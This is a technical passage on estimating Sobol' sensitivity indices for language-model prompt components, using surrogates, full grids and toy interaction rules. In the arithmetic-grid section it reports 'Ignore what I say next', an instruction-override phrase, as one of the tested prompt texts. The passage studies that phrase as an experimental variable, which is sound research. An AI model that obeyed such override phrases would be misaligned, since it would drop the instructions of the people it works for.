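Testing on held-out prompts can reveal that a surrogate is too simple or was fitted to too few prompts. Panin sets aside 15% of the runs, computes the RMSE on them and uses it in the bound. For large samples, this gives more cautious limits than the bootstrap, though the RMSE is unreliable when the held-out set is very small. Francom and Nachtsheim show the unexplained variance next to the indices so readers can see which effects are too small to trust.

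If the scores are noisy, even a perfect surrogate has a large held-out error. Running each held-out prompt twice lets the analyst separate the surrogate's error from the noise. The analyst subtracts the surrogate's prediction from both scores, multiplies the two differences and averages the products over the prompts. The noise in the two responses is independent, so it cancels on average and leaves the surrogate's mean squared error.

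The held-out prompts also have to come from the input distribution that the indices describe. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) shows what can go wrong otherwise. It simulates 17 language-model agents that each decide at every step whether to hold back, stay or advance, so 100 steps take 1,700 model calls. A surrogate predicted the probabilities of the three choices from numerical descriptions of what the other agents were doing. One version correctly predicted that the language model would stay when the others were arranged symmetrically, but in the situations that arose in collective runs, it predicted staying where the language model moved. The researchers revised the surrogate, froze it and tested it on 44 new runs.

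### Using data that already exist

The analyst can fit the surrogate to existing scores, such as those from an earlier experiment or the logs of a service. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, estimates first-order indices from such a sample. The analyst fits any suitable learning algorithm to one part of the data. In the other part, the analyst sets component $i$ to the same level in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for each level. The estimated index is the variance of these averages divided by the variance of the predictions.

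Vannucci proves that the surrogate-based estimate converges to the correct index if the surrogate's error goes to zero as the data grow. Random noise in the scores doesn't bias the limit, because the denominator is computed from the surrogate's predictions rather than the scores. If the surrogate isn't flexible enough for its error to go to zero, the estimate can still be wrong however much data there is.

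Total indices depend more heavily on the surrogate. Logs seldom contain two prompts that differ only in the persona, so the surrogate has to predict the output for the missing prompt. Vannucci does not estimate the total index and instead proposes refitting the model with many subsets of the inputs to test how much the predictions depend on whether input $i$ is available. The resulting measure is useful for choosing predictors, but it is not a share of the output variance.

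According to Panin's bound, if the data come from a different input distribution than the desired one, the RMSE under the desired distribution is at most $\sqrt{r}$ times the RMSE measured on the data, where $r$ is the largest ratio between a prompt's desired and actual probability. Suppose the logs contain the document in 90% of the prompts and the analyst wants indices for 50%, with everything else the same. Prompts without the document must then be weighted five times as heavily, so the RMSE could be up to $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$ times the value measured on the logs. If the desired distribution includes a combination that never occurs in the logs, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

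Vannucci's method also assumes that the inputs are independent of each other and unrelated to the noise. Data from an experiment that randomised the components meet this condition, but the logs of a working service usually don't. For example, the service's search may find a document more often for easy questions. If the logs omit question difficulty, the surrogate will attribute to the document right answers that the model would have given anyway. Recording difficulty as an input removes this bias, but the document and the difficulty still vary together, which is the problem discussed in "Components that do not vary independently".

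## Variance shares measured in language models

An additive surrogate gives nearly correct total indices if the interactions between prompt components are small. Measurements so far suggest that the size of these interactions depends on which parts of the prompt vary. When researchers change only short pieces of text around a fixed question, the components' separate effects usually explain about 70–90% of the variance. When the question or case also changes, a component's interaction with the question or case is often larger than the component's own average effect.

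### A full grid for one sum

The most complete data come from an arithmetic experiment by Lauziere and colleagues, which used a prompt with an instruction and ten worked sums. The experiment tested every combination of these parts and scored the results by token probabilities, so any variance an additive fit leaves unexplained must come from interactions.

The additive regressions have one coefficient for each of the seven instruction texts and ten worked sums. Their adjusted R² is 0.72 for Mistral-7B and 0.76 for GPT-OSS-20B, and the adjustment for the number of coefficients is negligible with 8,192 prompts. Interactions therefore account for about 28% of the variance in Mistral-7B and 24% in GPT-OSS-20B.

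The paper doesn't report Sobol' indices, but they follow from its coefficients. A worked sum with coefficient $b$ contributes $b^2/4$ to the variance. The instruction contributes the variance of its eight values, which are the seven coefficients and a zero for the empty string. In GPT-OSS-20B this variance is 1.576, and the ten worked sums add 0.311. Together they make up 76% of the total, so

$$S_{\text{instruction}} = 0.76 \times \frac{1.576}{1.576 + 0.311} \approx 0.63.$$

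The same calculation gives all the first-order indices:

| Component | $S_i$, Mistral-7B | $S_i$, GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction (eight levels) | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| "0+1=1" | < 0.01 | 0.03 |
| "1+1=2" | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| "1+2=3" | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| "2+3=5" | 0.05 | < 0.01 |
| "1+4=5" | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "1+2=4" (false) | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| "1+3=2" (false) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| "4+3=5" (false) | 0.01 | < 0.01 |
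| "1+0=2" (false) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| "2+2=3" (false) | 0.32 | < 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The five false sums have a combined share of 0.64 in Mistral-7B and 0.08 in GPT-OSS-20B, where the instruction matters most. The total variance also differs, as the standard deviation of the probability of "5" across the grid is about 0.20 in Mistral-7B and 0.35 in GPT-OSS-20B.

Nearly all of the instruction's share in GPT-OSS-20B comes from two texts, "Pretend you're a math expert" and "Ignore what I say next", each of which lowers the score by about 3. Among the other six levels the variance is 0.09 instead of 1.58, so an analyst who left those two texts out would have found a far smaller index. The drop may also overstate how much the two texts hurt the model's answers, because the score counts only the first token after the equals sign. A model that writes a few words before the right answer would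 also get a low score.

### Where the missing variance sits

Lauziere and colleagues then added interactions among up to four worked sums, but not interactions with the instruction. Their best fits have an adjusted R² of 0.86 for Mistral-7B and 0.80 for GPT-OSS-20B. Interactions among the worked sums therefore explain about 14% of the variance in Mistral-7B, half of what the additive fit left unexplained, and about 4% in GPT-OSS-20B.

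These fits narrow the range of the instruction's total index, because its interactions can only contribute to the variance left unexplained. In Mistral-7B, the index is at most $0.02 + 0.14 = 0.16$. In GPT-OSS-20B, it lies between 0.63 and 0.83, while no worked sum's total index can exceed $0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30$, so the instruction ranks first by either index. The top rank is less certain in Mistral-7B, because the total index ranges for "2+2=3" (0.32 to 0.60) and "1+3=2" (0.19 to 0.47) overlap.

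The coefficients also show that the instruction interacts with the worked sums in GPT-OSS-20B. With "Pretend you're a math expert", the average score is 0.17. Scores can't be negative, so adding "1+3=2" to these prompts can lower their average by at most 0.35, from 0.35 to zero. Over the whole grid, adding it lowers the average by 0.745, so it must lower the average by more than that under some other instructions.

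Most interactions among the worked sums involve false ones. An algorithm that added only statistically significant terms chose 19 pairs for Mistral-7B and 21 for GPT-OSS-20B, and all but one pair for each model included at least one false sum. When both sums in a pair were false, the interaction was usually positive (11 of 14 pairs in Mistral-7B and 7 of 9 in GPT-OSS-20B), so a second false sum tends to do less harm than it would alone. The largest such coefficient the paper mentions for Mistral-7B is +0.574, for "1+0=2" with "2+2=3". If no interaction among three or more sums contains this pair, it contributes $0.574^2/16 \approx 0.021$, or about 8% of the variance.

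### Irrelevant text and log-odds

Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured how much irrelevant text affects the answer to a two-option question, such as whether the model prefers 5 or 7. They used four kinds of text:

| Text | Components | Levels of each |
|---|---|---|
| List of animals | 10 | 200 |
| Story with paraphrased sentences | 20 | 10 |
| Story with typing errors | 20 | 6 |
| Technical metadata | 12 | 6 |

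They paired each kind of text with three questions and tested 16 open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Phi and OLMo families. For every combination, they ran 12,000 random prompts and fitted an additive regression to the log-odds of the two answers. The median R² on held-out prompts was about 0.75, and 90% of the values lay between 0.54 and 0.93.

Interaction explains only part of the shortfall. For the animal lists, the regression estimates almost 2,000 coefficients from at most 12,000 prompts, and errors in those coefficients also lower the held-out R². Full grids avoid this problem. Boix-Adsera and Tessler drew 20 animals at random, assigned two to each of ten positions, and ran all 1,024 possible lists. They repeated this with 16 different draws and averaged the variance shares. These grids gave the earlier figures for Qwen2.5-7B, 87.3% for single components and 96.8% with pairs included.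 Pairs alone therefore explain 9.5%, and larger combinations explain 3.2%.

In Llama-3.1-8B, single components and pairs of components together explained 95.2% of the variance. The results were similar for lists of 12 and 14 animals, and for ten sentences with one paraphrase each.

The shares for Qwen2.5-7B imply that the ten total indices sum to at least $0.873 + 2 \times 0.095 + 3 \times 0.032 \approx 1.16$, while the first-order indices sum to 0.87. The average first-order index is therefore 0.087, and the average total index is at least 0.116. Ranking the components by first-order index would probably give nearly the same order as ranking them by total index, unless a few components account for most of the interactions.

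### Personas with many attributes

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) tested whether persona lines also combine additively when they are relevant to the question. They described each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents in 31 lines covering the person's country, nine facts such as age and health, and 21 personal values such as how much the person cares about nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 survey questions as each respondent.

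An additive regression on the 31 attributes had an average held-out R² of 0.695 for Gemini's answers, 0.731 for GPT-5-mini's, and 0.192 for the real respondents'. The models' values ranged from 0.41 to 0.92 across the questions.

Sampling noise accounts for some of the variance that the regression leaves unexplained in GPT-5-mini's answers. Suchecki and Florès asked 1,000 of the personas every question three times. On a scale where the variance of the human answers is 1, the variance between repeats was about 0.10. GPT-5-mini's answers had a total variance of 0.615, of which the regression left 0.147 unexplained. Subtracting the noise leaves about 0.05 for interactions and errors of fit, which is 10% of the variance in the model's average answer. The calculation is rough because it mixes averages from different samples, but it suggests that GPT-5-mini combines the lines of a persona almost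 additively.

The personas describe real people, however, so their attributes aren't independent. Country is correlated with income, for example, and many of the values are correlated with each other. The R² therefore isn't a sum of first-order indices. To divide it among the attributes, Suchecki and Florès added them to the regression in many random orders and averaged the gain in R² from each. Personal values accounted for about 70% of the explained variance in GPT-5-mini, 53% in Gemini and 37% in the human answers.

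The attribute that explains the most variance depends on the question. For GPT-5-mini, caring about nature accounted for 70% of the explained variance in worry about climate change, and belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% of the explained variance in support for reducing income differences. Each question had its own regression, so these differences between questions do not lower the R². In an analysis that also varied the question, they would be interactions between the question and the attributes.

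### Short personas and other prompt choices

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements place a respondent between −10 and +10 on an economic and a social axis. Each prompt had no persona, a centrist persona, or a persona from one of the compass's four corners, such as "Libertarian Left". For each model, persona and level of numerical precision, they sampled 300 of the 134,400 possible combinations of language, instruction wording, answer labels and several other features.

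The analysis of variance estimates first-order effects. Language was one of the strongest influences apart from the persona, often shifting the output by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Three hundred prompts are enough to estimate an average for each of 14 languages (about 21 prompts per language), but too few to estimate every interaction. The variance that first-order effects don't explain may therefore include interactions, but the design can't show which ones.

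If the two halves of a persona are treated as separate components, the results show an interaction between them, because the effect of "Libertarian" depends on whether "Left" or "Right" comes with it. Without a persona, 70% of Gemma-3-27B's answers on the social axis pointed in the libertarian direction. A "Libertarian Left" persona raised this to 94%, but a "Libertarian Right" persona left it at 70%. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-32B were 69%, 89% and 68%.

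Debevc and colleagues also measured how the variance changes with temperature. In the four largest models, the total of sampling noise and variation between prompts stayed roughly the same, but variation between prompts made up more of it at low temperatures, especially in the Qwen models. Variance shares measured at different temperatures are therefore not directly comparable.

### Rewritten complaints

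Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, studied personas that the prompt never states but the writing style suggests. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, instructed to keep every fact, each rewrote consumer complaints in 36 styles, one for every combination of two ages, three kinds of area, two education levels and three social statuses. Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of text, then chose among three remedies. The remedies were presented in all six orders, so each complaint has $36 \times 2 \times 6 = 432$ scores. The score used here is the probability of a monetary remedy.

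Priest divides the variance within complaints, which excludes the differences between one complaint and another:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Persona, averaged over all complaints | 0.04% |
| Persona × complaint, the same in both models' rewrites | 1.5% |
| Other interactions between persona, rewriting model and option order | 0.06% |
| Shifts in all 36 versions of a complaint, depending on which model rewrote it | 47% |
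| Complaint × persona × rewriting model | 39% |
| Option order and noise | 12% |

Measured by variance, the persona's effect on individual complaints is almost 40 times as large as its average effect, although both are small. Its total index is much less certain. Each combination of complaint, persona and rewriting model has only one text, so the 39% mixes the persona's effects with the accidental wording of that text. The total index could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.41, depending on how much of the 39% is due to the persona.

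Priest attributes most of the 39% to wording, and a direct comparison supports this. When two different models rewrote the same complaint, Jev's probabilities differed by almost the same amount whether the persona was the same (0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1) or different (0.092). A second rewrite for every combination would separate the two sources, much as a second response to the same prompt reveals sampling noise.

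Some of the variance could also come from rewrites that changed the facts. One auditor model flagged 3.3% of the rewrites as changing a fact that could affect the remedy, and another flagged 11.7%. But when Priest removed the rewrites that either model had flagged, two versions of a complaint still led to different monetary decisions nearly as often as before.

These shares are fractions of a small total variance. Making the facts stronger or weaker changed Jev's average remedy 75 times as much as switching between the two personas that differed most. Variance grows with the square of an effect, so an on/off component that changed the facts would contribute more than 5,000 times as much variance as one that switched between those personas, and the persona's share would be close to zero.

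### When the task varies too

Other studies also find that the effect of a prompt choice depends on the question or task. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh defined 2,592 combinations of six choices that researchers make when they use language models as survey respondents: the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the tone of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of examples. On a question about gun control, framing alone explained 16% of the variance and the model 6.5%. On the other two questions, the model explained more of the variance than any other choice.

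No choice besides framing explained more than 6.5% of the variance on gun control, so all six first-order shares add up to at most $0.160 + 5 \times 0.065 = 0.485$. At least half of the variance therefore comes from interactions or sampling noise. Interactions could account for more of the variance here than they could in the arithmetic grid, but this doesn't prove that they do.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) divides the variance of 60,112 safety results among the model, the benchmark and the scaffold, which is the software and instructions that organise a model's work. The benchmark alone explains 15.1% of the variance. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark is 3.2 times as large as the scaffold's own effect. For DeepSeek on the TruthfulQA benchmark, the choice of scaffold changed measured safety by as much as 47.5 percentage points, although its average effect across all models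 and benchmarks was very small.

The context of a conversation can matter in the same way. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. They wrote the same persona in either a plain or a more descriptive format. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the descriptive format lowered cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%. Against four simple programmed opponents, the format changed cooperation by an average of 27.1 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the change was slightly smaller when it played itself than when it played the programmed opponents.

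Many researchers already have data they could use to calculate such interactions. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) examines whether a number mentioned earlier pulls a model's estimates towards it, using 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question and other choices. The measured pull ranges from below zero to above 1, and a pull above 1 is stronger than people usually show. The combinations form a full grid, so a variance decomposition would show which choices cause this spread and how much they interact.

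### Why the shares differ

The studies differ in their scores as well as their prompts, which makes the additive shares hard to compare directly.

| Study | What varies | Score | Additive share | What the rest contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boix-Adsera and Tessler, full grids | Irrelevant text, two levels each | Log-odds | 0.87 | Interactions |
| Boix-Adsera and Tessler, random prompts | Irrelevant text, 6–200 levels each | Log-odds | 0.75 (median) | Interactions, estimation error |
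| Lauziere and colleagues | Instruction and worked sums | Probability ratio | 0.72 and 0.76 | Interactions |
| Suchecki and Florès | 31 persona attributes | Survey answer | 0.70 and 0.73 | Interactions, noise, estimation error |
| Crainic and colleagues, gun control | Model and five prompt choices | Survey answer | At most 0.49 | Interactions, noise |

The scale of the score explains only part of the difference. Suppose that many small components add up exactly in log-odds, and that the log-odds are normally distributed around zero. The separate effects then explain more than 90% of the variance in the probability if the standard deviation of the log-odds is 2, and about 80% if it is 5. If the score only records which answer is more likely, the share is $2/\pi$, or about 64%.

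In the arithmetic experiment, Mistral-7B's probabilities have a single peak, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.20. With this distribution, saturation should produce interactions of only a few percent, not the 28% measured, so most of Mistral-7B's interactions would probably remain on the log-odds scale. Saturation could matter more in GPT-OSS-20B, whose scores form two separate groups. Calculating log-odds from the same 8,192 probabilities would test this without running either model again.

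A more likely explanation for Mistral-7B is that the worked sums are relevant to the answer and partly redundant. One false sum may already make the model less likely to calculate correctly, so a second would have less effect. The animals in an irrelevant list have no such relation to each other. But relevant components don't always interact strongly. With Suchecki and Florès's personas, the answers to many questions depend mainly on one line of the persona, so the lines interact little.

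The number of levels could also matter. The full grids of animal lists had two levels per component, while the random prompts had up to 200. More levels allow more combinations that behave unusually. These two experiments can't isolate that effect, because the random prompts also covered more models, questions and kinds of text. Adding levels can also change a component's own share (see "Components with unordered alternatives").

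These additive shares don't prove that the components work independently of one another, because even a rule that requires several components at once can have a high first-order share under some input distributions (see "What strong interactions do to the indices").

### The gap for frontier models

Most of the detailed measurements come from fairly small open models, and the shares may not carry over to larger ones. Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models and found that the effects of words and small word combinations changed less under small changes to the prompt in larger models and in models with supervised fine-tuning. These effects are not functional ANOVA terms, but the result suggests that how a model combines parts of a prompt changes with size and training.

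Literature searches found no study that uses a surrogate to compute total indices over the prompt components of a current frontier model. Guo and colleagues used the closest method, but their inputs were internal parts of a language model. Boix-Adsera and Tessler fit additive surrogates to responses from closed models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, but reported no variance shares for those models.

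Collecting enough responses for a full grid can be practical. Ten on/off components give 1,024 prompts, so ten responses to each takes 10,240 responses. That is fewer than the 12,000 that Boix-Adsera and Tessler collected from one version of GPT-5.6 to fit their surrogate.

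## What strong interactions do to the indices

Single components explained most of the variance in several of the measurements above, but that doesn't prove that a language model handles the parts of a prompt separately. The rules below show why and are small enough to check by hand. Each scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the components are on/off and vary independently.

### A word that reverses the answer

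Suppose we vary two components of the prompt "True or false: chickens lay eggs." The animal is either chickens or dogs, and a negation ("do not lay eggs") is either present or absent. The output score is the probability of "true", and the model always answers correctly.

| | No negation | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 1 | 0 |
| Dogs | 0 | 1 |

This pattern is called *exclusive-or*. If all four prompts are equally likely, the average score is 0.5 for prompts with chickens, with dogs, with the negation and without it. These averages all equal the overall mean, so both first-order indices are 0. But changing either component while holding the other fixed always moves the score from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so both total indices are 1.

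Neither index shows which component matters more. Both components have the same first-order index as a persona line that has no effect, and both have the maximum total index. Switching to log-odds can help when saturation causes the interaction, but it wouldn't help here because the negation raises the score for one animal and lowers it for the other.

Real prompts contain such words, as in Qin and colleagues' example question about which of four animals does NOT lay eggs. The choice of score can also create an exclusive-or by accident. If the evidence in a prompt favours one of two options, and the analyst varies both the evidence and the order of the options but scores the probability of the letter "A", the evidence has a first-order index of zero, because it favours "A" in one order and "B" in the other. Scoring the content of the chosen option instead gives the evidence an index of 1.

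Adding terms for pairs of components to a surrogate solves the problem for two components but not for three. If "It is false that" can also appear before the statement, the score depends on all three components at once, and a regression with every pair has an R² of zero. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for scores that rate the interaction of each pair of inputs. On a three-way exclusive-or, some of these scores are zero for every pair. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of +1/4 or −1/4, which a reader could mistake for real pairwise interactions.

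Methods that select components one at a time also have trouble with strong interactions. *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening* (Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya, 2026) proposes an algorithm that repeatedly adds the variable that most increases the explained variance. The proof that it finds a sufficient set is for continuous inputs and assumes that, while the set is incomplete, adding some single variable would increase the explained variance by at least a fixed amount. In the egg example, neither the animal nor the negation increases it alone. If the prompt also had a persona with a slight effect, the algorithm would probably choose the persona first and might then stop.

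### Two passages that are both necessary

Suppose a question asks where the author of a novel was born, and one passage names the author while another gives the birthplace. The model needs both passages to answer. Idioms can work similarly. In an example from Qin and colleagues, "green" and "hand" mean a beginner only when they occur together.

Let each passage be present with probability $p$. Both are present with probability $p^2$, so the variance of the score is $p^2(1-p^2)$. With the first passage present, the average score is $p$, and without it the average is 0. These averages have a variance of $p^2 \cdot p(1-p)$. For the total index, note that the first passage makes a difference only if the second is there, which has probability $p$, and the score then has a variance of $p(1-p)$. Dividing both by the variance of the score gives

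$$S_i = \frac{p}{1+p}, \qquad ST_i = \frac{1}{1+p}, \qquad \text{interaction} = \frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

| Probability of each passage | $S_i$, each | $ST_i$, each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

The model follows the same rule in every row, but interactions account for 82% of the output variance at $p = 0.1$ and 5% at $p = 0.9$.

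The best additive fit at $p = 0.9$ predicts a score of 0.99 with both passages, 0.09 with one and −0.81 with neither. The true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Only the last prediction is badly wrong, and one prompt in a hundred has neither passage, so testing on held-out prompts from the same distribution would show little error.

The indices for exclusive-or change in the same way. If only 10% of the statements are about dogs and only 10% contain a negation, each component's first-order index rises from 0 to 0.39 and its total index falls from 1 to 0.61. This happens because most of the prompts are now "chickens lay eggs", which becomes false if the animal is switched to dogs or a negation is added, and the two changes rarely occur together.

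### A high additive share does not imply an additive rule

Geneticists have long argued about this, because they also divide variance among factors that are roughly on or off, with the two states seldom equally common. *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) averages results for 86 traits from Australian twin studies and reports a correlation of 0.58 between identical twins and 0.29 between fraternal twins. Purely additive genetic effects would produce roughly this two-to-one ratio.

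They then calculated how much of the variance would be additive if genes did interact. For two genes that combine much like the animal and the negation, the additive share is 0 if the variants of both genes have a frequency of 0.5, and 0.88 if one variant of each has a frequency of 0.1. (The egg example gives 0.78 at 0.1; the figures differ because people carry two copies of most genes.) Since many gene variants are either rare or nearly universal, Hill and colleagues conclude that interactions between genes are unlikely to generate much interaction variance. Monnahan and Kelly (2015), in *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, studied 11 pairs of gene regions in a wildflower. They found abundant interactions but still estimated that most of the genetic variance was additive.

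Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits*, accept the arithmetic but object to using it as evidence that interactions are unimportant. The usual analysis fits the additive terms first and assigns only the remaining variance to interactions. When Huang and Mackay fitted the interaction terms first, those terms also captured much of the variance, even in simulated traits that were purely additive. For human height, interaction terms for randomly paired gene variants explained slightly more variance than the additive terms did.

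Prompts have the same ambiguity. At $p = 0.5$, the best additive fit explains 67% of the variance of the two-passage rule. If the score is instead additive, with half a point for each passage, a regression whose only term is "both passages are present" also explains 67%.

How much we can infer from a high additive share therefore depends on the input distribution. When each passage is included half the time, the two-passage rule can't produce an additive share above 0.67, so it can't by itself explain the 0.87 that Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured in their balanced grids of irrelevant text. But if a service includes each passage nine times out of ten, a share of 0.95 in its logs would not be evidence against such a rule.

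### Two passages that each suffice

Suppose instead that both passages contain the whole answer, so the model needs only one of them. The score is 0 only if both passages are absent. This is the previous rule applied to absences, so the formulas are the same with $1-p$ in place of $p$:

$$S_i = \frac{1-p}{2-p}, \qquad ST_i = \frac{1}{2-p}, \qquad \text{interaction} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

At $p = 0.5$, the two rules have identical indices:

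| | Both necessary | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| $S_i$, each | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $ST_i$, each | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Interaction | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Average score | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Score after removing one passage from the full prompt | 0 | 1 |
| Score after removing both | 0 | 0 |

A developer who wants to shorten the prompt can't remove anything under the first rule, but can remove either passage, though not both, under the second. The developer can't tell from the indices which rule applies.

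In the ±1 coding, the rules are $0.25(1 + a + b + ab)$ and $0.25(3 + a + b - ab)$. Their interaction terms have opposite signs, but squaring the coefficients removes this difference. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses the sign of a related measure to tell whether two search methods duplicate or complement each other. The next section covers indices that keep the sign. Changing the probabilities also separates the two rules. At $p = 0.9$, the interaction's share is 0.05 if both passages are necessary and 0.82 if either suffices.

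Tests that remove one component at a time from a complete prompt handle duplicates worse, because they give duplicated components no importance. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses such a test to find which of three prompt components most affects a model's answer. It removes each in turn, samples new answers, and picks the component whose removal changes the answer most often. If two components stated the same fact, removing either one would not change the answer, and the test would pick the third component even if its effect were slight.

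Duplicates are common in long documents, where a summary may repeat a number from a table. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked questions from a benchmark of long documents and found that for about one in five, a necessary fact also appeared outside the location listed as evidence. For financial reports, the share was more than half.

They then gave four models six pages each and covered the listed location. When the pages contained another copy of the fact, 76–94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had found, only 20–53% did. For facts with no known copy, covering the listed location left 11–33% of the answers correct. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 correctly answered questions per model, and some answers survived because the value was still visible in a figure or logo. Even so, a developer who used single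 deletions to decide what to cut could easily discard every copy of a fact.

Yuan and colleagues also tested an additive surrogate fitted to a text model's responses after random deletions. When the listed passage had a copy, it got about a third of its usual score, although all the copies together got about as much as a sole passage. The formulas above predict something similar. At $p = 0.5$, a passage that is the only source of the answer raises the average score by 1, while each of two duplicates raises it by 0.5. But variances depend on the squares of these effects, so the two duplicates together have only half the first-order variance of a sole passage.

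### Five clues

Some questions require more than two pieces of information. Suppose that a model can name the culprit in a detective story only if the prompt contains all five clues, and that each clue is in half of the prompts. In the ±1 coding, the rule is a product with one factor per clue:

$$f = \frac{1+x_1}{2}\cdot\frac{1+x_2}{2}\cdots\frac{1+x_5}{2}.$$

Multiplying this out gives 32 terms, each with a coefficient of 1/32. One of them is the mean. The other 31 have equal variances, so each single clue, each pair and each larger combination gets 1/31 of the total. With $n$ clues there are $2^n - 1$ such terms, and any given clue appears in $2^{n-1}$ of them. Therefore

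$$S_i = \frac{1}{2^n - 1}, \qquad ST_i = \frac{2^{n-1}}{2^n-1} = \frac{0.5}{1 - 2^{-n}}.$$

| Clues | $S_i$, each | $ST_i$, each | R² of additive fit | R² with all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.571 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.516 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With five clues, an additive surrogate misses 84% of the variance, and a surrogate with all pairs misses 52%. These figures also depend on the input distribution. If each clue appears in 90% of prompts, the additive surrogate misses 20%.

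A poor surrogate can lead an analyst to discard the components that matter. Suppose the probability of naming the culprit starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.80 if all five clues are present. A persona line adds 0.12 regardless of what else is in the prompt, and it is also in half of the prompts. The table gives the share of the score's variance that each fit assigns to all the terms containing a component.

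| | Additive fit | Fit with all pairs | True total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each clue | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Persona | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Both surrogates rank the persona above every clue. An analyst who used the additive fit and dropped everything below 5% would keep the persona and lose all five clues. The additive fit's low R² of 0.29 is a warning against dropping them, because each clue's total index could be as high as 0.74 (see "Estimating the indices through a surrogate").

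With longer conjunctions, a random sample may miss the effect. If the score changes only when all ten clues are present, the change occurs in just one of the 1,024 possible prompts. A full grid always includes that prompt, but 1,000 prompts drawn at random with replacement have a 38% chance of missing it, and the clues would then appear to have no effect on the score.

### Adding up total indices

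The sum of the total indices counts each interaction once for every component in it, so it comes to 2 in the egg example and 2.58 in the five-clue rule. Total indices therefore don't divide the variance among the components. A document with a total index of 0.80 is involved in effects that make up 80% of the variance, but other components may be equally involved in most of those effects.

Rescaling the total indices to add up to 1 doesn't turn them into correct shares of the variance. In the persona example, the six total indices add up to 2.33. Dividing by this sum would give the persona a share of 7%, although it has no interactions and explains exactly 16% of the variance.

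Adding total indices doesn't give the importance of a group either. In the first section's worked example, the total indices of the instruction and the document add up to 1.12, although the pair accounts for only 0.96 of the variance.

### What the two indices still reveal

These problems are a reason to report both indices rather than abandon them. In these examples, the gap between a component's two indices is large when the interaction is large. The gap is 1 for exclusive-or and 0.48 for each of the five clues. It is only 0.05 for two necessary passages at $p = 0.9$, where the interaction contributes little to the output variance.

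A total index of zero also remains a valid test of irrelevance, because an average of variances can be zero only if all of them are. If several components each have a total index of zero, no term of the functional ANOVA contains any of them, so the analyst can drop them all. Deleting components one at a time doesn't justify dropping several together, because removing either of two duplicates may not change the output even though removing both would.

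Sobol' indices apply only to the distribution of prompts tested. If one of two duplicate passages is in every tested prompt, the other has a total index of zero, but it becomes essential if somebody later removes the first.

A small index does not offer the same assurance as a zero. Suppose that a prompt's score rises by 0.80 if it contains either or both of two passages, and that each passage is in 99% of the prompts. A persona in half of the prompts adds 0.10. Each passage then has a total index of only about 0.02, because so few prompts lack both. Yet removing both passages would lower the score of nearly every prompt by 0.80.

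### A task that requires combining three months

Language models can solve tasks in which no single part of the prompt gives any information about the answer. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, a study from September 2026, used prompts that compare two lengths of time. In one example, a conference runs from January to March, and the model must name the month that is equally long after May. The answer, July, is the third month plus the gap between the first two. The researchers varied the three months independently over the whole year, giving $12^3 = 1{,}728$ prompts, and used ten versions of the surrounding details.

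Suppose the output score is the probability of "July" and the model always answers correctly. The score is then 1 for one prompt in twelve and 0 for the rest. Fixing one or two of the months doesn't change this proportion, because the others can still lead to any answer. The three-way interaction therefore accounts for all of the variance, and each month has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. If the score were correctness instead, it would be the same for every prompt, so there would be no variance to divide.

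The study applied the functional ANOVA to the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next, rather than to an output score. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers split the activations at the last token into a mean, three single-month terms, three pairwise interactions and a three-way interaction. They measured each interaction's share of the variance by summing variances over all the coordinates, as Gamboa and colleagues do for outputs with several coordinates.

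In the middle layers, the interaction between the first two months mostly depended on the gap between them. This interaction's share peaked at layer 15 and began to fall around layers 17–18. At about the same depth, the three-way interaction's share rose sharply, and the three-way interaction came to depend largely on the answer.

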